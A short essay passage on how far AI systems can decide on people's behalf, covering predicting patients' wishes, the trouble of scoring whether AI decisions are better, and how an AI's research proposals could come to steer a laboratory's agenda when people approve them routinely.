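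Sometimes a person already has a preference that an AI system could discover. A patient who cannot speak may have clear wishes, and a system that had read years of her letters might predict them better than her family could. But a patient who can speak may be unsure whether six more months of life are worth the side effects of a treatment. Better predictions of the side effects would help him, but they wouldn't settle how much the extra months matter to him.

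Researchers cannot find out whether AI is better at this kind of decision by removing the person. They would still have to score the result, which means first deciding what counts as a good one. The software company's target had this problem, since AI could help double the number of pull requests, but the company could not tell from the count whether doubling it was worthwhile.

Many goals that AI systems might set are steps towards something else. An automated researcher that chose which protein to study would be setting its own research question, but it might do so because people wanted a treatment for a disease. It would direct more of the research if it also decided which diseases mattered most. People could let this happen without formally giving up any authority. If the head of a laboratory approves whatever projects an AI system proposes, the system's proposals will determine what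 the laboratory studies.
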